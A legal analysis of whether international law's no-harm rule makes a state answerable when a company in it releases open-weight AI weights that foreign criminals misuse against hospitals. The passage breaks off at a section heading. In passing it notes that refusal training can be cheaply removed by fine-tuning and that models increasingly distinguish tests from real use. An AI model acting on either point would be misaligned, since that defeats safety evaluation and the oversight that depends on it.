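# Open-weight AI release and the duty of states not to harm other states

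## Open-weight release and the duty not to harm other states

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an artificial intelligence model in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. The no-harm rule of international law requires every state to take reasonable care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm in other states. The rule may become relevant when a government lets a company in its country publish a capable model, and someone abroad uses the model to do serious damage in a third country. The injured state may want to complain about the government that allowed the release, as well as about the people who did the damage. Whether it has a case depends on how far the rule, which developed around smelter fumes and river pollution, can extend to other kinds of harm.

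### Weights and open-weight models

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist mostly of billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well. For the largest models, this takes months and a great deal of computing power. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and the model's published design can run the model without training it again.

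With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers. The provider can watch for signs of misuse, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. After an open-weight release, users run the model on their own machines, and the developer can do none of these things.

Safeguards inside the model are also weaker than they look. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the results of that training are stored in the same weights that the user now has. A user can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), describes the cost and effort of this as minimal and adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. Nobody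 can recall the copies once the weights are released, and licence terms do not help much. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, yet the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". In ordinary software, open source means that the code is public and that others may change and redistribute it; in science, the term also covers data and methods. Many AI developers who call a model open publish the weights but withhold the training data and often much of the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, which matters much more to researchers than to someone planning an attack, who needs only a working copy.

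As of September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models came from China. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and ranked them behind the best hosted American models but said the gap was narrowing. Companies elsewhere also publish weights, including Meta in the United States and Mistral in France. Copies spread quickly. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Half of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

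Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on when a developer should publish a model's weights. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration in favour of open-source AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it, and the text did not deal separately with the most advanced models. A state harmed by the misuse of a foreign model therefore has no agreed standard for releases to invoke against the government concerned, and must rely on general international law.

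### Where the no-harm rule comes from

The no-harm rule is part of customary international law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Custom binds states even if they have signed no treaty. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, reviewed the rule's history in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, beginning with a case about a smelter. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body and does not bind states as a judgment would, but lawyers give it great weight.

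Fumes from a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and caused damage in the United States. The two governments agreed at Ottawa in 1935 to arbitrate. An American, a Canadian and a Belgian sat on the tribunal, according to the United Nations' record, *Trail smelter case* (1941). In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage done between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law. Its second award, in 1941, set the lasting rule that no state has the right to use its territory, "or permit the use of its territory", so as to cause injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury was clear and convincing.

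The words about permitting the use of territory are the relevant ones for AI. Canada governed the place where the smelter stood but did not run the smelter itself.

For some decades this was a weak basis for a general rule. Principle 21 of the declaration adopted at the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm said that states may exploit their own resources as they see fit, but are responsible for ensuring that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment elsewhere. Three years later, the lawyers who prepared a student mooting competition still doubted that this was law. In a memorandum kept by the International Law Students Association, they predicted that counsel would be "hard pressed" to show a generally accepted norm against cross-border pollution, and called state practice "rather limited". In 1992 the Rio Declaration repeated the Stockholm text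 almost word for word as its Principle 2. Neither declaration is a treaty, and both owe their legal importance to later developments.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice answered a question from the General Assembly about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. In its answer, the Court stated that every state has a general duty to make sure that activities under its jurisdiction and control respect other countries' environment. It described this duty as "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment", which settled the doubts of 1975, at least for pollution.

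The first full application of the rule to a modern industrial project was the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised one of the largest pulp mills in the world on the bank of a river that forms its border with Argentina, despite Argentina's strong objections. As Payne (2010) recounts, a treaty obliged Uruguay to notify and consult Argentina before it authorised the mill, and Uruguay had not done so. Argentina won on that point but lost on its larger claim that Uruguay had breached its substantive duties to protect the river by letting the mill open. The judgment also supplied the usual modern wording of the rule, that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment.

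Lawyers give the rule several names. The Court speaks of a duty to prevent significant harm. Kreuzer (2024) calls it the harm prevention rule in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, a study of how it applies to hacking. Kreuzer also starts the line of cases earlier, with the *Alabama* arbitration of the 1870s between the United States and Britain over ships that Britain had failed to detain. Starting there makes the rule look less tied to the environment than the Court's list does.

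### A duty of conduct

The no-harm rule imposes a duty of conduct. A state must exercise due diligence, which means making the effort that a state in its position, facing that risk, could reasonably make. If it does so, it does not breach the rule even if harm crosses its border. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, wrote in the commentary to its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm (the Prevention Articles) that the duty "is not intended to guarantee that significant harm be totally prevented".

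For example, a state that properly licenses and inspects a chemical plant near its border has not breached the rule if an accident that no inspector could have foreseen poisons a shared river. A state that does not inspect such a plant may well have breached the rule, even if the plant runs for years without a leak.

The second half of this example used to be uncertain. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, explains that *Pulp Mills* and a later pair of cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua seemed to suggest that a state that failed to take the required precautions would violate the rule only if harm followed. In 2025 the Court resolved the uncertainty. Responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not". Harm becomes relevant when the injured state seeks compensation.

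In 2025 the International Court of Justice listed the elements that determine how much effort a state must make. The state first needs a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make it work. The demands on that system rise with the risk, which depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so even a small chance of very grave harm can require considerable care. The standard also rises with new scientific knowledge and with the state's own resources. A state that lacks the means to obtain and act on the relevant science may be excused for failing to act, but this is unlikely to apply to a country rich enough to have a leading AI developer.

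Uncertainty about the danger does not fully excuse a state. A state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and it must seek the information it needs to judge the risk. Procedurally, the state may also have to ensure that someone assesses the risk before an activity that may do significant damage abroad, and may have to notify and consult the states in danger. Brunnée concludes that failing to assess the risk could by itself violate the rule. All of this concerned the climate and the environment, and applying it to software requires a further argument.

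### Attribution and failure to prevent

A company, rather than a government, published the model. Newcomers to the subject often raise this as an objection, but it does not settle whether the state breached its duty not to harm other states.

International law has tests for attribution, which means treating conduct as a state's own act. The Commission set them out in a separate text, its 2001 articles on state responsibility (the State Responsibility Articles). The acts of a ministry, court or army count as acts of the state, but those of a private company ordinarily do not, with exceptions such as when the company acts on the state's instructions. If the injured state had to show that the developer was in effect part of the government, most complaints about open-weight releases would fail at once.

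Under the no-harm rule, an injured state does not have to show that a private developer's conduct is attributable to another state, because the breach is that state's own failure. Some participants in the climate proceedings argued that states do not answer for the emissions of private firms, and the International Court of Justice replied that the question "does not arise". States have a duty to regulate private actors as a matter of due diligence, and a state can be responsible for failing to take the necessary legislative and regulatory measures. The reasoning in *Trail Smelter* is less clear, because the tribunal declared Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, which sounds like attribution, but then took the modern approach of describing a duty of the Canadian government to ensure that the smelter operated properly.

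Inaction is the clearest case, but a government can also fail in this duty through its actions. The Court's examples of conduct that may be wrongful include licensing fossil fuel exploration and subsidising fossil fuels. Governments give AI developers comparable support. The US Department of Energy runs an initiative to promote open-weight models, and Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to buying better and safer ones. Support is not in itself a breach, and funding tied to safety conditions might count as part of a state's diligence. But a government that has paid for a release will find it hard to claim later that it had no influence over it.

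On Kreuzer's account, a state has a duty to act against risks that arise on its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control, because it is close to those risks and has the power to influence them. Private ownership of the equipment does not remove that power.

### The running case

In a hypothetical case, a private developer in State A trains a capable model and publishes the weights. State A knows of the developer's plan beforehand and does not intervene. A criminal group in State B downloads the model, fine-tunes away its refusals, and uses it to break into the computer systems of hospitals in State C. The systems go down, the hospitals cancel operations, and patients die. Nobody in the government of A or B told the group to do it.

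State C complains against State A, though it also has an obvious complaint against the group, if anyone can find its members, and perhaps one against State B for harbouring them. Under the no-harm rule, A is the state of origin, where the risky activity took place, and C is the affected state. C accuses A of failing to do something about the release, not of attacking its hospitals.

The example deliberately leaves some facts open because the answer depends on them. The group may have had other models available that would have served nearly as well. The developer may or may not have tested the model for hacking ability before publishing it. A may have had a law that allowed it to delay the release, or no law on the subject.

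### The argument against State A

C's case needs five premises.

1. The release is an activity under A's jurisdiction that the no-harm rule covers.
2. The misuser's choice does not take the harm outside the rule.
3. The release added significantly to the risk.
4. A knew or should have known of that risk.
5. A had reasonable measures available and did not take them.

If all five hold, A failed to exercise due diligence and breached its duty to C. If A can refute any of them, this argument fails, but C might still have a narrower complaint that A never had anyone assess the risk. *Pulp Mills* shows that a state can breach its procedural duties without breaching its substantive ones, although Argentina had a treaty to rely on there and C has none.

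C should have little trouble establishing jurisdiction, since the company and its staff are in A and A can make laws for them. It is harder to show that the rule covers harm to a hospital's computer network, because the Court's modern statements of the rule refer to the environment, which in its usual sense does not include such a network. Kreuzer reads the older cases as protecting the legal interests of other states in general, and points out that *Trail Smelter* contains a broad sentence about protecting other states from injurious acts by individuals. C's claim depends on a reading like this being correct.

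The smelter's fumes needed only the wind to cause damage, but in the running case the harm also depended on a group of people who chose to attack hospitals, in a country where A has no police. A will say that the group is responsible for the harm. C will answer that it blames A for failing to regulate the developer, which A could have done the whole time, and not for failing to restrain the group. Whether this argument is valid is probably the most contested legal point in the case.

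The remaining premises depend much more on evidence. C requires comparing the world after the release with the world as it would have been without it. The AI literature calls this comparison marginal risk, and it is hard to make precisely. Knowledge is easier to establish, at least in general terms, because Kreuzer notes that it is enough that a state ought to have known of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. A government with a nominee on that panel could hardly claim not to have known about the general problem, but it might not have known what this particular model could do. The same report warns that models increasingly distinguish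 tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn it into law. Both states can use this finding to argue about whether A took reasonable measures. A can argue that it did what nearly every other government did. C can argue that the Court ruled out leaving the matter to companies when it required legislation and enforcement. C probably has the stronger argument if the risk was serious and A had no system at all. Its case would be much weaker against a government that required tests and acted on the results.

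Winning on all five would establish the breach but would not automatically entitle C to compensation. To award compensation, the International Court of Justice requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, so C would have to connect A's failure to regulate with the damage in C's hospitals, through the developer and then through the group. C could instead ask only for a finding that A breached its duty and for an end to the failure. According to Brunnée, the obligations to stop a breach and not to repeat it apply even where there has been no harm.

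C would also need somewhere to bring the claim, because the Court can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. C would have few close precedents, so its lawyers would have to argue from cases on other subjects. The decisions that the Court named in 2025 when it traced the rule concern fumes, sea mines, nuclear weapons, pulp mills and works along a river. Kreuzer has sections on cybercrime laws, software vulnerabilities and the protection of critical infrastructure, but none on the publication of AI models. *Beyond the Binary* and Hedlin's article discuss open-weight release directly, but treat it as a problem of standards, safety research and industrial policy.

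## Whether a release falls within the no-harm rule

The most detailed written version of the rule is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or Prevention Articles. States have never adopted them as a treaty, although the UN General Assembly has repeatedly commended them, as Kreuzer notes. They matter as evidence of what customary international law requires. Both sides in the running case would start with them, because Articles 1 and 2 define the activities that the duty covers, and one phrase in Article 1 gives State A its best chance of ending the case early.

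An activity must meet four conditions to fall within the no-harm rule. International law must not prohibit it. It must take place in the territory of the state of origin, or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control. It must involve a risk of significant harm in another state. And the harm must come from the activity's "physical consequences".

State C can easily meet the condition that international law does not prohibit the activity, since no general rule forbids a company to publish a model. C need not argue that such a rule exists, because the Commission explained that a state can fail in its duty of prevention even when the activity itself is lawful. An affected state gains a right to be involved in managing the risk, but no veto over the activity.

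The risk condition depends on both probability and magnitude. Article 2 covers a high probability of significant harm, a low probability of disastrous harm, and the range between them. It excludes a very low probability of harm that would be merely significant. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. The Commission also made the test objective, so a risk counts if a properly informed observer would have seen it at the time, even if the people in charge underestimated it or did not know about it. The two states need not share a border. Harm includes damage to people, property and the environment, so the deaths of patients would count. Lawyers disagree about whether purely digital or economic losses count, but C's claim does not depend on them.

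### Which state is the state of origin

In the running case the developer and its staff are all in State A, but a release can easily involve more countries. Article 2 defines the state of origin as the one where people plan or carry out the activity, whether in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The International Law Commission treated territory as the dominant link, and when two states have competing claims to regulate the same activity, the state with the territorial claim prevails. Jurisdiction also covers activities outside a state's territory that international law authorises it to regulate, such as those on a ship that flies its flag on the high seas.

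"Control" here means that a state exercises power over a place without any legal right to do so, as an occupying army does. The Commission's example is South Africa, which kept running Namibia after losing the right to administer it. The term does not cover controlling a company or holding the password to an account.

Suppose that a laboratory in State A uploads its model's weights to a platform that a company runs from State D. A is a state of origin because planning is enough under the definition, and staff in A trained the model, decided to publish it and sent the files. This largely defeats any argument by A that the publication happened in D, where the public obtained the files.

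D is probably a state of origin too, since hosting and distributing the files is an activity in its own territory. Where more than one state has jurisdiction, the Commission expects each to comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly. Neither A nor D can therefore excuse itself by blaming the other. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reaches the same result for a facility that two states run together, in a passage that Kreuzer quotes.

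Under the law of the sea, a coastal state must let foreign ships pass peacefully through its waters. Because international law limits the coastal state's power over such a ship, the Commission put the duty to prevent harm from it on the flag state. D could not escape the duty in the same way by arguing that the files were only passing through, because no comparable rule obliges it to tolerate a file on a platform in its territory. Kreuzer goes further and argues that even a state through which data merely travels keeps some duty of care, because it has some power to intervene.

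If the platform's staff work in D but its servers are in another country, that country has the territorial link to the storage, while the people who can delete the file are in D. It is more sensible to treat the platform's decisions as an activity in D and the storage as an activity in the other country than to give the territorial link priority. Each government would then be judged only on what it could have done.

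The drafters of the Articles argued at length about a similar split between a company's home and the place where it operates. Pemmaraju (2023), the lawyer who led the drafting from 1997, writes in the history *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that they had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal. The plant was in India, but Union Carbide, an American company, controlled and managed it. Developing countries objected to being held responsible for risks that a foreign company controlled and that they had no means of assessing. In 1989 Julio Barboza, who then led the work, proposed that a state of origin should have obligations only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. He later revised the proposal to presume such knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy the developing countries either.

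Article 1 as adopted contains no such condition. A poor country that hosts a small office of a foreign AI company would therefore be a state of origin for a release from that office, although its duty of due diligence would be lighter than a rich country's. The company's home country could be a second state of origin, especially if managers at headquarters planned the release.

If a volunteer in State E copies the files to a mirror site on a server there, E is the state of origin for the mirror. A has no territorial link to that server and usually no authority over the volunteer. A is still linked to the original release, which was a separate activity. But A could not have ordered the removal of a server in E, so to argue that A should have done more, C has to point to steps that A could have taken before the upload.

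If the attackers in State B took their copy from the mirror in E, A will say that the harm came from E. C can answer that copying is the ordinary and foreseeable result of publishing a file for anyone to download. If there were mirrors in fifty countries, each could in theory be a state of origin for its own copy, perhaps including B and even C, but few would have had much influence on the outcome. Only A could have affected every copy at once, and Kreuzer bases the duty on that kind of power.

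A modified model is the hardest case to assign to a state. Suppose that someone in State F downloads A's model, retrains it and publishes the result, and that the attackers use F's version. F is the state of origin for the modified model. Whether A is also a state of origin for the risk that materialised depends on what the retraining did. If F's developer only removed the refusals, the ability to break into computers was already in the weights released from A. An informed observer would also have foreseen the change, since removing refusals takes so little work. If F's developer spent months teaching the model to break into networks, A has a good argument that the dangerous ability originated in F. The most useful evidence would be a test of the original weights with their refusals removed, because it would show how much of the ability was there before the retraining.

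### Physical consequences

C can therefore usually show that A is a state of origin. The requirement of physical consequences is a much bigger problem for C. A court is unlikely to treat it as an accident of drafting, because the phrase was in use long before the final draft. Pemmaraju records that Barboza used it in a 1986 proposal. A working group of the International Law Commission included it in the draft articles of 1996, and the Commission kept it in the drafts of 1998 and 2001.

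The Commission explained in its commentary that the link between the activity and the harm must be "of a very specific type". The consequence must arise, or be capable of arising, from the very nature of the activity. The activity must have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality. The Trail smelter easily meets this test because smelting ore produces fumes, and the fumes damaged the land.

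The Commission illustrated the limit with a stockpile of weapons. Keeping weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in a war, so the risk of such use does not bring the stockpile within the Articles. But the Articles can cover the risk that the stockpile will blow up by accident because of the explosive or incendiary materials in it.

An earlier version of this passage was less favourable to claims like C's. The draft commentary that the International Law Commission (2001) circulated on 1 June 2001 required the consequence to arise from the nature of the activity "in response to a natural law" and to flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". The final text in the Commission's 2001 Yearbook omits both phrases. The rest of the paragraph, including the part about the stockpile, is almost the same.

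C could argue that the Commission considered excluding all harm that passes through a human decision and then chose not to. This inference is weak, because the Commission gave no reason for the change in either version and may only have been tidying up. It shortened other parts of the same commentary over the summer, dropping two whole paragraphs about overlapping jurisdiction and temporary control. The stockpile example also makes much the same point without the missing words, since a war, unlike an accidental explosion, starts because somebody decides to start it. Still, A cannot quote the June wording as the Commission's settled view. That wording would have fitted the running case badly anyway, because "policy decision" suggests a government choosing to fight rather than a criminal gang deciding to act.

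Even without the June wording, A has a straightforward argument that open weights are outside the Articles. Weights are numbers, and they do not burn, leak or explode. The servers that store them are physical objects, but their heat and electricity use harm nobody in C. The hospitals suffer because a group obtained the model, altered it and used it against them. A can add that if the Articles do not cover the use of stored weapons, which are made to do damage, they can hardly cover the misuse of a general-purpose program whose uses are mostly harmless. The patients' deaths do not help C, because the Commission left the use of bombs in war outside the Articles even though bombs kill people.

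### Replies from the Commission's own text

C might first object that the owner of a stockpile keeps the weapons and decides whether to use them, whereas a developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone, including some people who are bound to have bad intentions. Possession may not entail use, but worldwide distribution makes some misuse very likely. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, and it is one reason states have separate treaties on arms transfers. But it addresses only half of the test, because the activity must also have a physical quality that produces the harm, however likely the misuse is.

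Another passage looks more helpful to C. The Commission wrote in its general commentary that people have become better at tracing the chain of causation from an activity to a harm, "and even the several intermediate links" in it. It concluded that operators of hazardous activities must therefore take all the steps needed to prevent harm. The upload, the download, the fine-tuning and the break-in could all be intermediate links, and investigators might be able to trace them.

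However, the passage gives C only limited support. In the same sentence, the Commission described the chain as the physical link between cause and effect. Mercury from a factory, for example, may pass into a river, then into fish, and then into the people who eat them. That chain has several links, but nobody in it chooses to poison anyone. The passage therefore helps answer the objection that the hospitals are too remote from the developer, because it shows that a long chain can qualify, but it does not show that a chain can qualify when one of its links is a crime. It also comes from an explanation of why prevention is good policy, whereas the test for what the Articles cover is in the commentary to Article 1.

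C has a better reply, based on the reason for the limit. The Commission adopted it to keep the topic "within a manageable scope" by excluding harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, such as a central bank's decision to raise interest rates, which may hurt neighbouring economies. Publishing a program that can shut down a hospital is very different from setting such policies. The Commission also declined to attach a list of covered activities, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make it out of date, and admitted that it could not forecast every future form of transboundary harm.

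A can reply that the Commission's purpose was narrow but the test it adopted to achieve that purpose is broad. The Commission left the list of activities open, but it did not relax the conditions that each activity has to meet. If C complains partly that A subsidised open-weight models, A may even argue that the Commission meant to exclude exactly this kind of economic policy. That argument is weaker, because the activity in question is the developer's release and the subsidy is only background.

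The second half of the stockpile example could matter in a different case. Suppose someone builds an automated agent on the released weights, and it malfunctions and disables a network abroad. This is closer to the accidental explosion, because the harm comes from the model's behavior and nobody intended it. A court would still have to accept that a program's effect on a machine is a physical consequence. It might do so, because a computer that stops working is a physical fact. The running case would still fall outside the rule, because the attackers acted deliberately.

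On an ordinary reading, then, the Prevention Articles probably do not cover a release that other people deliberately misuse. C's replies make this conclusion less certain but do not overturn it.

### Whether custom goes further than the Articles

C does not have to win on Article 1. It can accept that the Articles do not apply and rely directly on customary law, because the Commission limited its topic for practical reasons and did not decide that states owe each other no duties in the cases it left out.

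Kreuzer makes the fullest argument for extending the rule beyond physical harm, which is that the Articles are one application of an older and more general rule. In 1887 the US Supreme Court held that a government must use due diligence to prevent anyone inside its territory from wronging a nation with which it is at peace. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber reasoned that a state's sovereignty over its territory carries a duty to protect the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice gave the idea its best-known form in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". None of these statements mentions the environment or physical consequences. Kreuzer adds that the rule also applies in international economic law, where the harm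 is often not physical.

The best evidence of governments' views comes from the debate about hacking. By May 2024, according to Kreuzer, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Finland, the Czech Republic, Germany, Ireland and the members of the African Union had accepted the no-harm rule as binding in cyberspace. Chile, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana and Peru had supported it in an Organization of American States report, and Iran had endorsed its core.

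Other governments disagreed. Argentina denied that the rule was binding in cyberspace. Israel saw voluntary cooperation between states but no practice that would support a customary duty. New Zealand was "not yet convinced" that such a duty had emerged. The United Kingdom wanted a UN report to leave the subject out, because states differed over whether a binding duty existed. South Korea proposed talks on whether to make due diligence a legal obligation, which implies that it was not one yet. Kreuzer plays down these doubts, arguing that no state has developed a substantial critique of the rule's relevance. That seems too generous, because C depends on the rule being binding, and several of these governments declined to accept that it is.

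States still disagree about the legal status of due diligence, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), an article by the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for "internationally wrongful acts" by digital means, but they made this norm voluntary. Its wording is also a problem for C because, as Kreuzer points out, an act is internationally wrongful only if it is attributable to a state. Read literally, the norm would therefore not cover a criminal gang.

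The dispute is partly about how to prove custom. New Zealand and Israel seem to demand evidence of practice and legal belief specific to cyberspace. Kreuzer argues that less evidence is necessary when a specific duty follows logically from an accepted general one, and relies on a 1984 judgment in which the International Court of Justice set apart a small group of norms that states need in order to coexist. Some scholars go further and would require states that want an exception for digital technology to prove that one exists. C would need an argument of this sort, because it could point to little or no practice on model weights specifically. The International Law Commission allows such deduction only as an aid, and with caution. The deduction must also go further here than it did for hacking, since C would have to show that a state must regulate the publication of software that hackers elsewhere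 might use, rather than only act against hackers on its own territory.

Even if more states accepted that the rule applies in cyberspace, a gap would remain. The *Corfu Channel* formula covers the use of a state's territory for harmful acts. In the running case, the attackers worked from B, and only the publication happened in A, whose law may well have allowed it. If the rule covers only harmful acts that start in a state's territory or pass through it, C's complaint belongs against B. Kreuzer states the rule more broadly, as a duty to prevent harm from known risks that emanate from a state's territory, and a dangerous model published in A fits that description quite well. But C has to persuade a court that this broader version is the law, and the governments that have accepted the duty for hacking have not clearly accepted that version.

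C's prospects also depend on which country State A is. France, where Mistral publishes its models, has accepted the rule as binding in cyberspace, so C could quote France's own position against it. China, which produces most of the capable open-weight models, supported the UN expert reports, but the norm in them is voluntary. The United States has mentioned due diligence in cyberspace mainly as a matter of protecting itself, and took no position on the rule in the report of the Organization of American States.

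The International Law Commission has returned to the subject and may eventually settle some of this. In 2025 it took up due diligence as a separate topic and put Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, in charge (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2025). That September, Ridings told European governments' legal advisers that some state practice, largely states' positions on cyberspace, treats the *Corfu Channel* duty as separate from the duty to prevent environmental harm (Ridings, *Due Diligence in International Law*, 2025). She also asked which rights of other states would trigger such a duty, a question that C would have to answer for its hospitals. In her view, the climate advisory opinions had not decided the legal character of due diligence. She discussed the same uncertainty in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, asking whether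 the Court had allowed for the possibility of a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

Other members of the Commission are wary of moving rules from one field to another. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, noted that several states in the climate proceedings had argued for a duty that reaches beyond environmental harm. He warned against using environmental law as a template for every other field, and asked whether a duty tied to territory suits problems such as those in cyberspace. He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its more specific environmental version. On that view, the significance threshold and the impact assessment requirement belong to the prevention principle.

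This arrangement would help C over Article 1, because a limit in the specific version need not apply to the foundation. But it would weaken C's fallback complaint that A never had anyone assess the risk, because the duty to assess is best established in environmental law. Knowledge could also become harder to prove. The test under the Prevention Articles is what an informed observer would have seen, and states must look for dangerous activities, whereas the *Corfu Channel* duty applies to what a state knowingly allows. Kreuzer reads this to include what the state ought to have known, but in 2021 the UN experts described a state that is aware of a wrongful act or has been notified of it in good faith. UNIDIR notes that they did not require states to monitor all activity on their networks. If a court took the same approach to releases, a government that had never asked what a model could do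 might be in a better position than one that had tested it.

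## Misuse by people in other countries: what courts and tribunals have held

If a court accepts that the no-harm rule can cover harm done through software, State A will blame the attackers. It could argue that it never owed State C a duty to guard against other people's crimes, that its own failure did not cause the damage, or that it should pay for only part of the damage. Judges and arbitrators have treated these as separate issues. Their decisions mostly go against State A on duty, but some help it considerably on causation.

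### The *Alabama* arbitration

The oldest case, that of the *Alabama*, is also one of the closest on its facts. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard in Liverpool built the ship for the Confederate navy, at first under the number 290. American diplomats warned the government of Britain, which was neutral in the war, while the ship was being built, but the order to detain her came too late to carry out. She left Britain unarmed. Two other vessels from Britain brought her guns and equipment to waters near Terceira, in the Azores, and she went on to raid United States merchant shipping.

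Britain, the United States, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil each named one of the five arbitrators who decided the dispute at Geneva in 1872. All five found that Britain had failed in its duties over the *Alabama*, although the British arbitrator gave separate reasons. The award ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold to settle all the American claims.

Several of the majority's reasons would count against State A. A neutral government's diligence had to be in "exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the countries at war. Britain could not plead that its laws gave it too little power to act, which is the defence a government without an AI statute would be most likely to raise. A Nassau court's acquittal of another cruiser, the *Florida*, did not excuse Britain either.

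The arbitrators in the Alabama claims said that "the ultimate step, by which the offence is completed" cannot absolve the offender. They were referring to the Confederacy's commissioning of the ship as a warship after she left Britain, which they held did not cancel the earlier breach of neutrality. They did not hold that later conduct by other people never matters. Still, they found Britain liable even though the ship was armed and carried out all her raids after leaving Britain.

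The award is weaker authority on where the duty came from. In 1871 the two countries agreed on three rules for the arbitrators to apply, which appear in Trans-Lex's *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain, 1871 (Washington Treaty)*. A neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping or arming a vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was intended for war against a friendly country. It also had to try to stop such a vessel from leaving if someone there had specially adapted it for use in war. In the same article, Britain declared that it did not accept these rules as the law in force during the war. It agreed only that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to follow them. According to The London Gazette, its lawyers at Geneva called the obligation "a voluntary undertaking". C therefore cannot cite the award as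 proof that customary law imposed the duty in the 1860s.

The arbitrators' ruling on a third ship helps A. The *Sea King* left London as a merchant vessel and became the Confederate cruiser *Shenandoah* near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously cleared Britain of any failure before the ship reached Melbourne. By three votes to two, they found Britain negligent from then on, mainly because extra men were secretly recruited for the ship there.

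The award does not explain why Britain was blameless over the *Sea King*'s departure, but the treaty's rules suggest it was because the ship left as an ordinary trader. In The London Gazette's *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel*, by contrast, even Britain's own lawyers discussed the *Alabama* as a vessel with "special adaptation for warlike use". A general-purpose model looks more like the *Sea King*, since most people who download it plan to use it peacefully. But if the released weights could already be used to break into hospital networks once someone removed the refusals, the attackers' fine-tuning was more like mounting guns on a hull designed to carry them.

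Even then, the cases differ in what the government knows. The American diplomats were warning about one ship and one customer. A government that allows an open-weight release may be almost certain that somebody will misuse the model but not know who.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice decided *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) without relying on a special agreement about the rules. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain reported 44 dead and 42 injured. It argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the Court found the evidence too weak and treated the minelayers as unknown.

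Albania lost anyway, because it had not warned anyone about the mines. The Court derived the duty to warn from elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of shipping, and each state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Albania's counsel had conceded that it would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn ships, so the parties argued over whether it had known.

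The Court refused to presume that a state knows whatever happens on its territory, but it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because a victim usually cannot collect direct proof inside another country. Albania had been watching the strait closely. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts thought the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. In a test on a moonless night, observers at an Albanian look-out post could see and hear a blacked-out motor ship. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Albanian coastguards also saw the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion and did nothing.

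C therefore does not have to identify the group in State B or catch its members. If the only tests of the model's hacking ability are in the files of A's government or the developer, C can ask a court to draw inferences from other facts, although the Court accepted such inferences only where they left no room for reasonable doubt. On this approach, general knowledge that criminals use AI would not be enough, just as general knowledge that navies lay mines would not have been enough against Albania.

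The judgment better supports a complaint that A failed to warn than a complaint about the release itself. Suppose A's own tests had shown that the model could break into a system that many hospitals use, and A told nobody. A warning would have taken little effort and might have let C repair the weakness, so A would be in much the same position as Albania. The judgment gives less support to the claim that A should have stopped the release, because Albania's fault was failing to warn of a danger already in its own waters.

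### Influence over the people who do the harm

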